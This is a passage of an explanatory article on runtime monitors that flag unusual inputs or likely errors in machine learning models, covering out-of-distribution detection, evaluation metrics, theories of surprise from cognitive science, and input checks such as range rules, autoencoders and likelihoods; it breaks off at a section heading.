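# Runtime monitoring of machine learning models for surprising or anomalous predictions

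## What a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a machine learning model's predictions while the model is in use. It accepts each prediction or flags it as suspect, or raises an alarm about a whole series. The idea comes from dependability engineering, the discipline of keeping systems working despite faults, where similar components have names such as "checker", "guardian agent" and "safety bag". The usual example applications are self-driving cars, surgical robots and aircraft, because a wrong prediction there can injure people within seconds.

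*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that assigns a class to every pixel of a street scene. The model was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of annotated street images that has no class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the model must therefore assign the dog's pixels to a wrong class. Most classifiers have this limitation because they rely on what *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the closed set assumption, that the classes in the training data are the only ones that exist.

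One might hope that it would at least return a low probability. Often it does not, and part of the reason is arithmetic. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, z for each class, and then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, so none is left for the possibility that an input belongs to no known class. They also depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 6, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of about 99%, and logits of −4, −9 and −10 give it the same probability even though they are low for every class.

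Such models are also nearly certain about ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, *ADS-C* (2026) reports a median top probability above 0.99999, so a mistake made with 99.9% confidence hardly stands out. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives a geometric reason why features can depart from their usual pattern with little effect on confidence. The image classifier ViT-B/16 represents each picture as 768 internal numbers, its features, before it computes the logits. The top probability is a single number, so around any given picture it changes, to a first approximation, along only one direction of that 768-dimensional space and doesn't change along the other 767. Confidence is still the standard baseline for predicting errors, and it is hard to beat. But Shin and Kim note that deployed vision systems accept confident predictions automatically,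 so they accept confident errors too.

### From input to alarm

Suppose a camera image x arrives. The model f computes a prediction f(x). The monitor computes an anomaly score s(x), a number that rises as the case becomes more unusual, from the image itself, from the model's features or from its output. It then compares s(x) with a threshold τ that engineers fixed in advance. If the score is at or below τ, the monitor accepts the prediction and the rest of the system acts on it. If the score is above τ, the monitor raises an alarm and the system does something else: the car slows down, a person takes over, or the software withholds its answer. Some monitors need only the image and can run before the model does, so that an unsuitable image never reaches it. (Many papers use a confidence score instead, which runs the other way, and accept a prediction when the score is high.)

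To score how unusual a case is, a monitor needs a reference for what is usual. Builders of monitors normally have plenty of ordinary data but few or no examples of the failures they want to catch. According to *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), the common solution is a one-class classifier, which uses the model's own training data to draw a boundary around normal cases and rejects whatever falls outside.

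The monitor errs when it flags a correct prediction (a false alarm) or accepts a wrong one (a missed failure). Raising τ reduces false alarms but increases missed failures.

### Testing before release, and the missing labels

Before release, developers measure a model's average accuracy on examples whose correct labels they have. A model that was right on 95% of the test images will probably be right on about 95% of similar images, but developers cannot tell from this figure which predictions will be wrong, and the figure may no longer hold once conditions change. Ferreira and colleagues consider it impossible to validate a model for camera images over the full range of conditions in which it is meant to work, because there are too many possible images.

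*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources, lists some of the reasons conditions change: incoming data shifts, data quality declines, and upstream software fails. A system can stay online and return well-formed answers while those answers get worse. Conventional software monitoring, which tracks response times and error rates, may not detect this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) therefore treats monitoring as a way to continue the safety argument, by checking that the assumptions engineers made at design time still hold years later.

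Correct labels are usually missing while a model is in use, so a runtime monitor can rarely check predictions against them. Fifteen of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed report this problem. Labels arrive late, never arrive, or are lost because somebody acted on the prediction. The last case is clearest in medicine, where a system's advice can alter the outcome (*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, 2026). If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and doctors intervene in time, the patient's recovery does not show that the warning was wrong.

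*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes one hospital system that uses a substitute for labels. A language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and software compares them with the output of an imaging model. The extracted diagnoses may contain errors, and they are available only after a radiologist has written the report. A monitor that must act before anyone relies on the prediction has to work from indirect evidence that something is unusual.

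### Operating conditions, training data and model errors

"Out of the ordinary" can mean at least three things, and researchers often conflate them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by which of three questions they are used to answer.

A runtime monitor can check whether a system is inside its operational design domain (ODD), the stated set of conditions under which it is meant to work. The term began in the car industry, and the European aviation regulator EASA has adapted it for machine learning components. An ODD can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. Dario and colleagues' ODD for software that finds the runway during a landing requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an aircraft within a set range of distances and angles, among other things. A monitor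 can check much of this with simple rules and other sensors, such as satellite positioning, without running the model.

A runtime monitor can check whether an input resembles the training data, without using the written specification. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not.

*Is this model wrong on this input?* Guérin and colleagues give this question a formal definition. Let X be the set of all possible inputs and Ω(x) the correct answer for input x. The scope of a model f is the set of inputs on which it is correct:

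D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An input outside D_f is out-of-model-scope (OMS). A perfect OMS monitor m returns m(x) = 0 (accept) when x lies in D_f and m(x) = 1 (reject) otherwise. A perfect OOD monitor follows the same rule with the in-distribution set in place of D_f. The OOD rule doesn't depend on the model f, so replacing f with another model trained on the same data leaves the OOD boundary unchanged, but it will probably change the scope and therefore the perfect OMS monitor.

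Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car built for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data cover it poorly if they include only a handful of images of it. The model may also fail to recognize a sign that the data cover well, because it did not learn that sign under the settings that gave the best overall score in training.

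OOD and OMS differ because a model can be right on an OOD input and wrong on an in-distribution one. Guérin and colleagues tested a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10 test images that they brightened step by step. At the strongest setting, its accuracy fell from 94% to 38%, but it still correctly labelled one extremely bright picture of a cat. An OOD monitor that rejected this picture would have raised a false alarm. The same classifier labelled an unaltered picture of a frog "ship". That picture came from the ordinary test set, so a perfect OOD monitor would have accepted it and missed the error. The boundary of OOD is also vague. At the mildest brightness setting, the classifier was still right 80% of the time, and it is unclear from the definition whether those images count as OOD.

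For these reasons, Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a proxy for the real task of catching errors, and they found it unreliable in their experiments. Their argument is persuasive when the purpose is safety. But checking whether an input is OOD still has some use, because a monitor can at least estimate how closely the input resembles the training data, while it can't compute D_f during operation without the correct answers.

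Some researchers disagree about how to apply the labels OOD and OMS. Guérin and colleagues hold that they are two ways of evaluating a monitor and that the same technique can serve for both. Dario and colleagues classify monitors by the data they use. They call any monitor that uses the model's features or outputs an OMS monitor, even if its inventors called it an OOD detector. They argue that an odd pattern in the features may come from an odd input or from the model mishandling a normal one, and that the monitor cannot distinguish between the two.

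A system can also check separately whether an input is in-distribution and whether the predicted label can be trusted. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give each check its own score and threshold, and accept a prediction only if it passes both. They trained two copies of a network on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, one using a technique that mixes patches from different training images. That copy was better at detecting foreign images (handwritten digits) but worse at ranking its own mistakes on familiar ones.

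### Kinds of shift, and drift

An input can be OOD because of a covariate shift or a semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the known labels still apply, as when a model trained on daytime images runs at night or a lens blurs. Hodge and colleagues describe this as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. In a semantic shift, the content itself is new, as with the dog on the road. Usage also varies here. Ferreira and colleagues use "semantic shift" only for known classes in unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck, and call unseen classes "novelty".

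How to respond to an alarm depends on whether covariate shift or an unseen class caused it. Under covariate shift, the correct answer is still one of the model's labels, and the model may well predict it. Removing noise or using a backup sensor can help. If the input belongs to an unseen class, none of the labels is correct, so the input is out of scope for every model with those labels, even after the image is cleaned up.

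Everything so far concerns single cases, but drift is a change over time, either in the inputs or in how they relate to correct outputs. Dirt that builds up on a lens over several months may never produce one image strange enough to cross the threshold, even though the average image has clearly changed. The relation to correct outputs can also drift while the inputs stay the same. For example, when a hospital revises its criteria for a diagnosis, the same kinds of patients need different labels, and inspecting a single scan would not reveal the change. Drift monitors therefore analyze batches or streams of cases, and they have to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that aims to do this without labels.

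### Two measures of a monitor

Researchers usually test single-case monitors on a mixture of normal and anomalous inputs and report two figures, AUROC and FPR@95. Take a monitor that has scored 20 in-distribution and 5 OOD inputs, with these invented results:

| Anomaly score | In-distribution inputs | OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
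| 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 3 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. With 20 normal inputs and 5 OOD inputs, there are 100 pairs. The OOD input at 0.2 scores higher than 9 normal inputs, the one at 0.4 scores higher than 15, and the three at 0.9 each score higher than all 20, for a total of 9 + 15 + 60 = 84 pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

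AUROC involves no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but less so for running them. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) points out that even a perfect AUROC means only that at least one threshold separates the two groups. The gap between them may be tiny.

FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the monitor accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. Lower is better. In the table, a threshold of 0.6 accepts 19 of the 20 normal inputs. It also accepts the OOD inputs with scores of 0.2 and 0.4, so FPR@95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Both measures work equally well for OMS detection if the columns hold correct and wrong predictions instead, but a monitor that does well on one version of the table may do badly on the other.

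"FPR" stands for false positive rate, and papers differ on which class is "positive". *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts in-distribution inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) counts OOD inputs as positive, so FPR@95 becomes the share of normal inputs flagged when the monitor catches 95% of the OOD ones. To reach 95% of five inputs, the monitor must catch all five, so the threshold has to drop below 0.2. At that threshold, 11 of the 20 normal inputs set off an alarm, giving the same monitor an FPR@95 of 55% on the same scores. AUROC stays at 0.84 under either convention, as long as the score's direction is reversed along with the classes. Some papers do not state which convention they use, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that a widely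 used benchmark and another paper report different quantities under the same name.

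## Surprise and expectation in cognitive science

A monitor raises an alarm when something departs from expectation, so its builder must decide what counts as expected and how to measure departures from it. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied the same problems in people and animals, and some builders of monitors have borrowed from their work. But cognitive scientists disagree about whether an event is surprising because it was improbable, because it changes what the observer believes, or because it is hard to explain. The same event can be surprising by one of these criteria and unsurprising by another.

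### Predictive processing

In the nineteenth century, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz argued that perception is a kind of unconscious inference, needed because the light that reaches the eye is ambiguous. For example, a small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image. *Beyond “Error-Correction”* (Calvo, Symons and Martín, 2012) traces modern theories of the predictive brain to Helmholtz's view.

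Predictive processing is a proposed mechanism for the inference. The visual areas of the brain form a hierarchy, in which low levels respond to small patches of the scene and higher levels to larger regions. In Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's 1999 model, each level sends down a prediction of the activity in the level below. The lower level subtracts this prediction from its activity and sends up only the difference, called the prediction error. The higher level uses the error to revise its estimate and sends down a better prediction, and the cycle repeats until the error is small.

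Rao and Ballard trained the model on patches of natural photographs. The units that carried the prediction error responded strongly to a short bar, but hardly at all when the bar continued past the patch they covered. In natural scenes a short edge is usually part of a longer one, so the higher level could predict the middle of a long bar from its surroundings, leaving little error. The same mechanism could explain why some neurons in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys behave this way.

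The same prediction error leads to a smaller correction when the evidence is poor. For example, a driver's brain might predict that the car ahead is 20 metres away when the visual signal indicates 26, an error of 6 metres. If the brain gives the error a weight of 0.5, the new estimate is 23 metres. In fog the visual signal is less reliable, so the weight might be 0.1 and the new estimate 20.6 metres.

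The philosopher Andy Clark extended the idea to perception and action in general in *Whatever next?* (2013), which presents brains as "essentially prediction machines". In *Surfing Uncertainty* he describes someone looking at a steaming cup of coffee. The brain guesses at the scene and uses the errors to refine its guess, and the person sees the guess that leaves the least error. The neuroscientist Karl Friston placed this inside a broader theory, the free-energy principle, which holds that living things survive by keeping their sensory input from becoming too improbable. They can do this by revising their beliefs to fit the input, or by acting so that the input fits their beliefs.

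*The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind* discusses the well-known objection that a creature that only tried to reduce its prediction errors should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because its predictions of darkness and silence would always come true. Engineers can face a similar problem when an expectation model keeps learning from a car's camera while the lens slowly clouds over. The model can learn to predict cloudy images, and its prediction error then falls as the camera gets worse.

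Builders of monitors have also drawn on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast, automatic judgment and slow, deliberate reasoning. Daniel Kahneman popularized these as System 1 and System 2. For example, a driver brakes for a shape on the road before working out what it is. Psychologists dispute whether the mind really contains two separate systems, but engineers can use the distinction either way, by running a fast check on every input and a slower one only on inputs that look odd.

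### Surprisal and Bayesian surprise

The simplest measure of surprise comes from information theory. The surprisal of an observation x is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave it:

surprisal(x) = −log₂ p(x)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and an event with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

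Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, argue that an improbable event need not be surprising. They start from an observer who considers several hypotheses M and gives each a prior probability P(M). After the observer sees data D, Bayes' theorem turns these into posterior probabilities P(M|D). Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of beliefs:

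Bayesian surprise(D) = Σ_M P(M|D) · log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)]

If the data change no beliefs, each ratio is 1, each logarithm is 0, and the surprise is 0. Itti and Baldi call the unit of surprise a "wow". Before weighting, a hypothesis contributes one wow when the data double its probability.

A coin shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the coin has two heads, and otherwise it is fair. Someone tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. A two-headed coin always does this and a fair one does it once in 1,024 attempts, so the probability of the result is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/1024, or about 1.1%. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the coin is two-headed rises to 0.01/0.011, which is about 91% before rounding. The Bayesian surprise is then

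0.912 × log₂(0.912/0.01) + 0.088 × log₂(0.088/0.99) ≈ 5.6 bits

Suppose instead that the ten tosses had given one particular mixed sequence, such as head, tail, tail, head, tail, head, head, head, tail, tail. Only a fair coin can produce it, so its probability is 0.99/1024, or about 0.1%. The observer, who was already 99% sure that the coin was fair, is now certain.

| | Ten heads | The mixed sequence |
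|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Surprisal | 6.51 bits | 10.01 bits |
| Chance of two heads afterwards | 91% | 0% |
| Bayesian surprise | 5.63 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Surprisal minus Bayesian surprise | 0.88 bits | 10.00 bits |

The mixed sequence has the higher surprisal but hardly any Bayesian surprise. The last row shows why the ranking reverses. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits surprisal into Bayesian surprise and a remainder, which measures how improbable the data still look after the observer has updated. Nearly all of the mixed sequence's surprisal is remainder, because the observer knows that the coin is fair, and a fair coin still has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that exact sequence.

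Surprisal also depends on how much detail the observer records. If the observer records only that at least one tail came up, the probability is almost 99% and the surprisal drops from 10 bits to about 0.02. The Bayesian surprise stays at 0.01 bits, because either description rules out the two-headed coin. This dependence on detail matters for images and text, where any exact input is extremely improbable.

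Television static is a standard example of how surprisal and Bayesian surprise differ. Each frame of random dots is unpredictable, so surprisal stays high for as long as the static lasts. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls this the "snow-screen paradox", because viewers soon lose interest. Bayesian surprise is high when the static appears but, like the viewers' interest, falls as they come to expect more of it. Itti and Baldi make the same point about a light that blinks against a still background.

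Itti and Baldi tested their measure, Bayesian surprise, on eye movements. Eight people watched selections from 50 video clips of street scenes, games and television, with four viewers for each clip. For 10,192 shifts of gaze, the researchers compared six computed maps of the image to find which best separated the places where people looked from places chosen at random. The map of Bayesian surprise did best, scoring nearly 20% higher than the runner-up, a map of visual outliers. About 72% of gaze shifts went to places more surprising than average, rising to 84% when all four viewers chose the same spot. This is good evidence that Bayesian surprise predicts where people look, but the calculation used only simple features such as colour, orientation and motion, and left out what the viewers believed about the story on the screen.

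Physiological measurements give Bayesian surprise some further support. *Seeing the Error in My “Bayes”* found that after children had made a prediction, their pupil responses correlated with the calculated change in their beliefs. Recordings of electrical brain activity are less clear. *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding* reports that earlier studies linked Bayesian surprise to one brain response, the P3a, and surprisal to another, the P3b, but its own measure of surprise correlated with both.

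The coin example also shows a serious limitation of Bayesian surprise. An observer who never considered that the coin might be two-headed starts out 100% sure that it is fair. That observer is still 100% sure after ten heads, or a hundred, so the Bayesian surprise is exactly zero.

### Surprise as difficulty of explanation

People are often surprised by things they had never considered. Someone watching television doesn't estimate the chance that a rock will come through the window, but is still surprised when one does. Foster and Keane, in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, propose that surprise is a person's sense of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. Losing a wallet is only moderately surprising because people can quickly think of explanations, such as that it was stolen or fell out. Losing the belt one was wearing is more surprising because few explanations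 come to mind, perhaps only that it was left at airport security.

Foster and Keane (2013), in *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do*, tested this on 40 students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the instructions. Each student read nine short stories and rated the outcome of each from 1 (not surprised) to 7 (very surprised). In one story, Rebecca swims in the sea, dries herself and notices that her skin has changed colour. Some students read that it had turned red, which has a familiar explanation, and others read that it had turned turquoise. Before rating the outcome, half of the students wrote down the first explanation they could think of, and the other half answered two easy comprehension questions.

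Outcomes with familiar explanations got an average rating of 3.92, against 5.73 for the others. This result doesn't favour the explanation account much, because turquoise skin is also less probable than sunburn, and Foster and Keane accept that a probability account would predict the same. The effect of the task is stronger evidence for it. Students who had to explain the outcomes gave an average rating of 4.40, compared with 5.27 for those who answered comprehension questions, although both groups read the same kinds of stories. Explaining lowered the ratings by about the same amount for both types of outcome.

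A defender of the probability account could reply that finding an explanation makes an outcome seem more probable. Foster and Keane call such replies ad hoc, because the probability account would not have led anyone to run the test. Their objection is fair as a judgment of which theory was more useful for designing experiments, but it doesn't rule out the reply. The students also rated their surprise after the task, so the experiment measured how surprised they felt on reflection, not their first reaction.

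Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, try to capture the first reaction with a formula. They propose that people are surprised when they notice a pattern that their current model of the situation does not account for. If P(x) is the probability of an observation under that model, and C(x) is the length in bits of its shortest possible description (given the model), the surprise is

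d(x) = log₂ [1/P(x)] − C(x)

Every particular sequence of 30 fair coin tosses has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰, so the first term is always 30 bits. An irregular sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so its surprise, d(x), is close to zero. In Maguire and colleagues' illustration, thirty zeros can be described in 18 bits, so their surprise is 12 bits. The observer needs no rival hypothesis, such as a trick coin, because the formula measures only how much shorter the description of the data could be. The gap suggests that a better explanation exists.

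In their experiment, 130 students tried to pick a real, randomly generated lottery ticket out of five number sequences, then did the same with a second ticket. The other four sequences in each set were more patterned, such as 2, 4, 5, 6, 10, 12. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, but 64% of the students identified the first ticket and 66% the second, which shows that they were sensitive to pattern. However, they ranked the sequences by likelihood and did not rate surprise, so the link from pattern to surprise rests partly on the theory.

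Maguire and colleagues consider their account equivalent to Bayesian surprise in the theoretical limit, not a refutation of it. They see Bayesian surprise as a measure of what an observer has learned once the event makes sense. People notice a cloud shaped like a dog, but it changes none of their beliefs, so it scores low on Bayesian surprise. In *Predicting Surprise Judgments from Explanation Graphs*, Foster and Keane suggest that probability-based accounts may suit events that people form expectations about, such as a coin toss or a race, and explanation-based accounts may suit events like a rock coming through a window.

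### How much does surprisal explain?

Researchers have debated surprisal longest in the study of reading. In 2001 John Hale proposed that a word takes more effort to process the less probable it is in its context, and Roger Levy developed the idea in 2008. In the common form of the theory, effort is proportional to the word's surprisal. Language models compute the probability of each next word, so researchers can now calculate surprisal for any text and compare it with the time people spend reading each word.

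The evidence for surprisal theory is mixed. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that support it, but also a large 2024 benchmark that found no evidence that surprisal explains the difficulty of sentences whose grammar misleads the reader. Researchers also disagree about how reading effort relates to a word's probability. If effort rises in proportion to surprisal, a fall in probability from 10% to 1% adds as much effort as a fall from 1% to 0.1%, because each adds 3.3 bits of surprisal. If effort rises in proportion to the fall in probability itself, as some researchers argue, the second fall adds only a tenth as much effort as the first. The two accounts differ most for very improbable words.

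Buxó-Lugo and colleagues object mainly to the conclusions researchers draw from language models' predictions. They compared three models of similar size (GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa) on about 3,000 unfinished sentences that people had completed. The best correlation between a model's probabilities and people's choices was 0.45. The final probabilities of GPT-2 and Pythia were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but the models reached them in different ways. When they examined each model's ten best guesses at every layer, Pythia's early guesses were largely strings of brackets and other symbols, while GPT-2's included many real words from the start. RoBERTa's guesses began as words, stopped being words in the middle layers and became words again at the end. They conclude that a good fit to human behaviour does not show how people process language, and that surprisal values from different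 models are not interchangeable.

They also point out that a popular collection of reading times, cited by more than 120 papers, was originally released with the times one word out of step with the text. Surprisal still fitted these data well. The mistake may be less damaging than it sounds, because a difficult word often slows the reading of the next one. But researchers were still measuring effort at a neighbouring word instead of the one they intended, and the good fit did not reveal the error.

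The paper's argument is convincing as a criticism of psychology, but much of it doesn't apply to monitoring. An engineer only needs surprisal to be higher when the monitored model is wrong, whether or not it explains human reading. The finding that surprisal depends on the model that computes it does apply, because a threshold that works with one model's probabilities may fail with another's.

### What engineers can borrow

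Predictive processing suggests giving the monitor its own model of what to expect and weighting each mismatch by the sensor's reliability. Monitors that compare a model's output with a learned model of the scene follow this design.

Surprisal is the easiest measure to compute because any model that outputs probabilities for what comes next provides it, but harmless noise can keep it high indefinitely. Bayesian surprise filters out such noise, but the engineer has to list the possible faults in advance and give each a prior probability. Bayesian surprise also fades once the observer has learned what is happening. If a camera fails and sends static, Bayesian surprise rises briefly and then drops, even though the camera is still useless. A monitor based on it should keep the alarm on until someone has dealt with the cause.

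The explanation account suggests testing whether known facts can account for a prediction, as monitors that require an explanation do. This could help with events that nobody listed beforehand. But explanations are hard to generate automatically. Foster and Keane's computer model predicted average surprise ratings well, with a correlation of 0.77, but it worked from explanations that people had already written. In the Rebecca experiment, the first explanation that came to mind was enough to lower surprise, and nobody checked whether it was true. A monitor that cancels an alarm whenever it finds a plausible explanation could likewise accept a wrong prediction.

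The brain is a reasonable source of ideas for monitors, but a monitor's resemblance to it is not evidence that the monitor works, although papers on monitoring sometimes present it as a point in a design's favour. One reason is that different mechanisms can produce the same resemblance. *From Local Learning to Global Prediction Through Layered Surprise Cascades* (Smith, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-layer network trained on handwritten digits. Each layer learned separately to have low activity when an image matched its label and high activity when it did not. The network had no dedicated error neurons and made no explicit top-down predictions, but its activity still resembled the surprise signals that researchers have recorded in the visual cortex of mice.

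Surprise in people and animals directs attention and learning, whereas a monitor has to catch a particular model's mistakes. Guérin and colleagues' classifier, for example, labelled an ordinary picture of a frog "ship". A monitor that perfectly reproduced human surprise at images would have accepted that label, because the picture itself was not surprising. Human surprise also causes false alarms, since people readily see meaningful patterns in random events. To find out whether a monitor does better, its builders have to count its false alarms and missed failures on the model it will be used with.

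## Checking inputs before the model uses them

The simplest runtime monitors check an input against written limits or the training data before the model processes it, without using the model's features or outputs.

### Range rules and image properties

Dario and colleagues' monitor for runway detection first checks that six readings of the aircraft's position and attitude are within range. For example, the distance to the runway must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, the roll angle between −10° and 10°, and the pitch angle between −8° and 0°. If any reading is out of range, the monitor rejects the image. Engineers can read and verify such rules, which helps with certification. The rules can also expose problems in the training data. Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic training images met the limits, and the researchers discarded the rest.

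Range rules can't detect a problem that no sensor measures. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog, blur and noise to test images, the position readings stayed the same. Their second check therefore computes four properties of the image: brightness, saturation (how vivid the colours are), entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the number of edges.

To build the monitor, they measured these properties in every training image and fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities with a fixed minimum and maximum, to each property. A quantile cut-off, such as 1%, then marks the extremes of each curve as out of range. Suppose the accepted range for brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.25 to 0.80. The monitor flags an image with a brightness of 0.15 even if its other three properties are within range. Checking more properties can cause more false alarms. If each range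 excludes 1% of ordinary images, the four checks together flag between 1% of them (when the same images fail every check) and 4% (when no image fails more than one).

The check works well for covariate shifts such as darkness or heavy blur. It is nearly useless against semantic shifts, because a dog on the road hardly changes a street scene's brightness or number of edges. It also accepts an image whose properties are each ordinary but rarely occur together.

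### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Engineers train it on ordinary inputs, so that the rebuilt version x̂ is as close as possible to the original x. The anomaly score is usually the mean squared error over the n numbers in the input, such as its pixels:

s(x) = (1/n) Σ_j (x_j − x̂_j)²

An autoencoder's code is too short to hold every detail of an input, so the network has to rely on regularities in the training data. Engineers hope that it will do a poor job of rebuilding inputs that lack those regularities, and it often does. In *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022), a network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits had its highest error, 0.062, on a picture of a shoe. In *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), the median error on galaxy images was 0.0012 and the largest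 was about ten times that, because the network blurred or missed fainter objects in the unusual images. The failure detector in *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) applies the same method to features extracted from video instead of raw pixels.

An autoencoder can miss anomalies because training lowers its reconstruction error on ordinary inputs but does nothing to keep the error high elsewhere. Suppose every training point has two equal coordinates, such as (1, 1) or (3, 3). An autoencoder can then store a single number and rebuild both coordinates from it. It rebuilds the anomaly (1, 2) as (1.5, 1.5), with a mean squared error of 0.25. But it rebuilds (1000, 1000) perfectly, although that point is far from all the training data. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that every fully trained linear autoencoder has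 such points at any distance from its training data. Most autoencoders are not linear, but many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Far from the training data, these units may stop switching on or off, and the network then behaves like a linear one.

Bouman and Heskes also trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s and searched its codes for one that decoded to a strange image. They found a shape that resembled none of the three digits and had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. They found this image by searching, so the result doesn't show how often a camera would produce one like it. A more practical worry is that the problem depended on the network's random starting values and sometimes appeared or disappeared from one round of training to the next. They recommend searching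 for such images before relying on an autoencoder.

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure with real digits. An autoencoder trained on 4s, 5s and 7s also rebuilt 1s well. The paper attributes this to the autoencoder's ability to rebuild shapes that lie between the three familiar digits. A shorter code would rule out more of these shapes, but it would also lose details of ordinary inputs, causing false alarms.

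A low reconstruction error can also mean only that an input is simple. Yamaç and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder (VAE), which keeps its codes close to a standard normal distribution, on sharp and degraded photographs. The VAE reconstructed blurred photographs better than sharp ones, because blurring removes fine detail that the VAE reproduces poorly. Under the strongest blur, reconstruction quality rose from 27.59 to 37.01 decibels, meaning that the squared error fell to about a ninth. The VAE's AUROC over seven blur settings was 0.133, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.504 over 16 settings of noise, blur, rain and underwater conditions.

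Their remedy is to give the network deliberately degraded copies of training images and train it to produce output close to the clean original and far from the degraded copy. This raised the AUROC over the 16 settings from 0.504 to 0.929. The gain extended to rain (0.946) and underwater images (0.967), neither of which had appeared in training. The method was less effective at detecting new content, with an average AUROC of only 0.713 when one CIFAR-10 class counted as normal and the other nine as anomalies. For that test, the researchers also chose which version of the network to keep by using known anomalies, which builders of monitors seldom have.

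### Flagging improbable inputs

Engineers can check inputs more directly by training a generative model to learn the distribution p(x) of the training inputs, then flagging any input with high surprisal, −log p(x). Christopher Bishop proposed a version of this in 1994. For images, p(x) is usually a probability density, which researchers call the likelihood.

Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) and found that it can fail completely. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes likelihoods exactly, on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, then gave it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They measured surprisal in bits per dimension, which is an image's surprisal divided by the 3,072 numbers in it. CIFAR-10's test images averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers 2.389, so the house numbers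 were less surprising by about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) averaged 2.958 bits on test images from the same dataset and 1.833 on handwritten digits (MNIST). Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models did not remove it.

A Glow model trained on house numbers did not show the same reversal, since it did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers. Under the CIFAR-10 model, images of a single colour had the lowest surprisal of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension, which suggests that smooth, simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) cites several studies with a similar explanation, that likelihoods depend mainly on low-level features shared by many datasets. The reversal may be less of a concern for engineers who monitor tables of sensor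 readings, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports that it is rare in tabular data.

### The typical set

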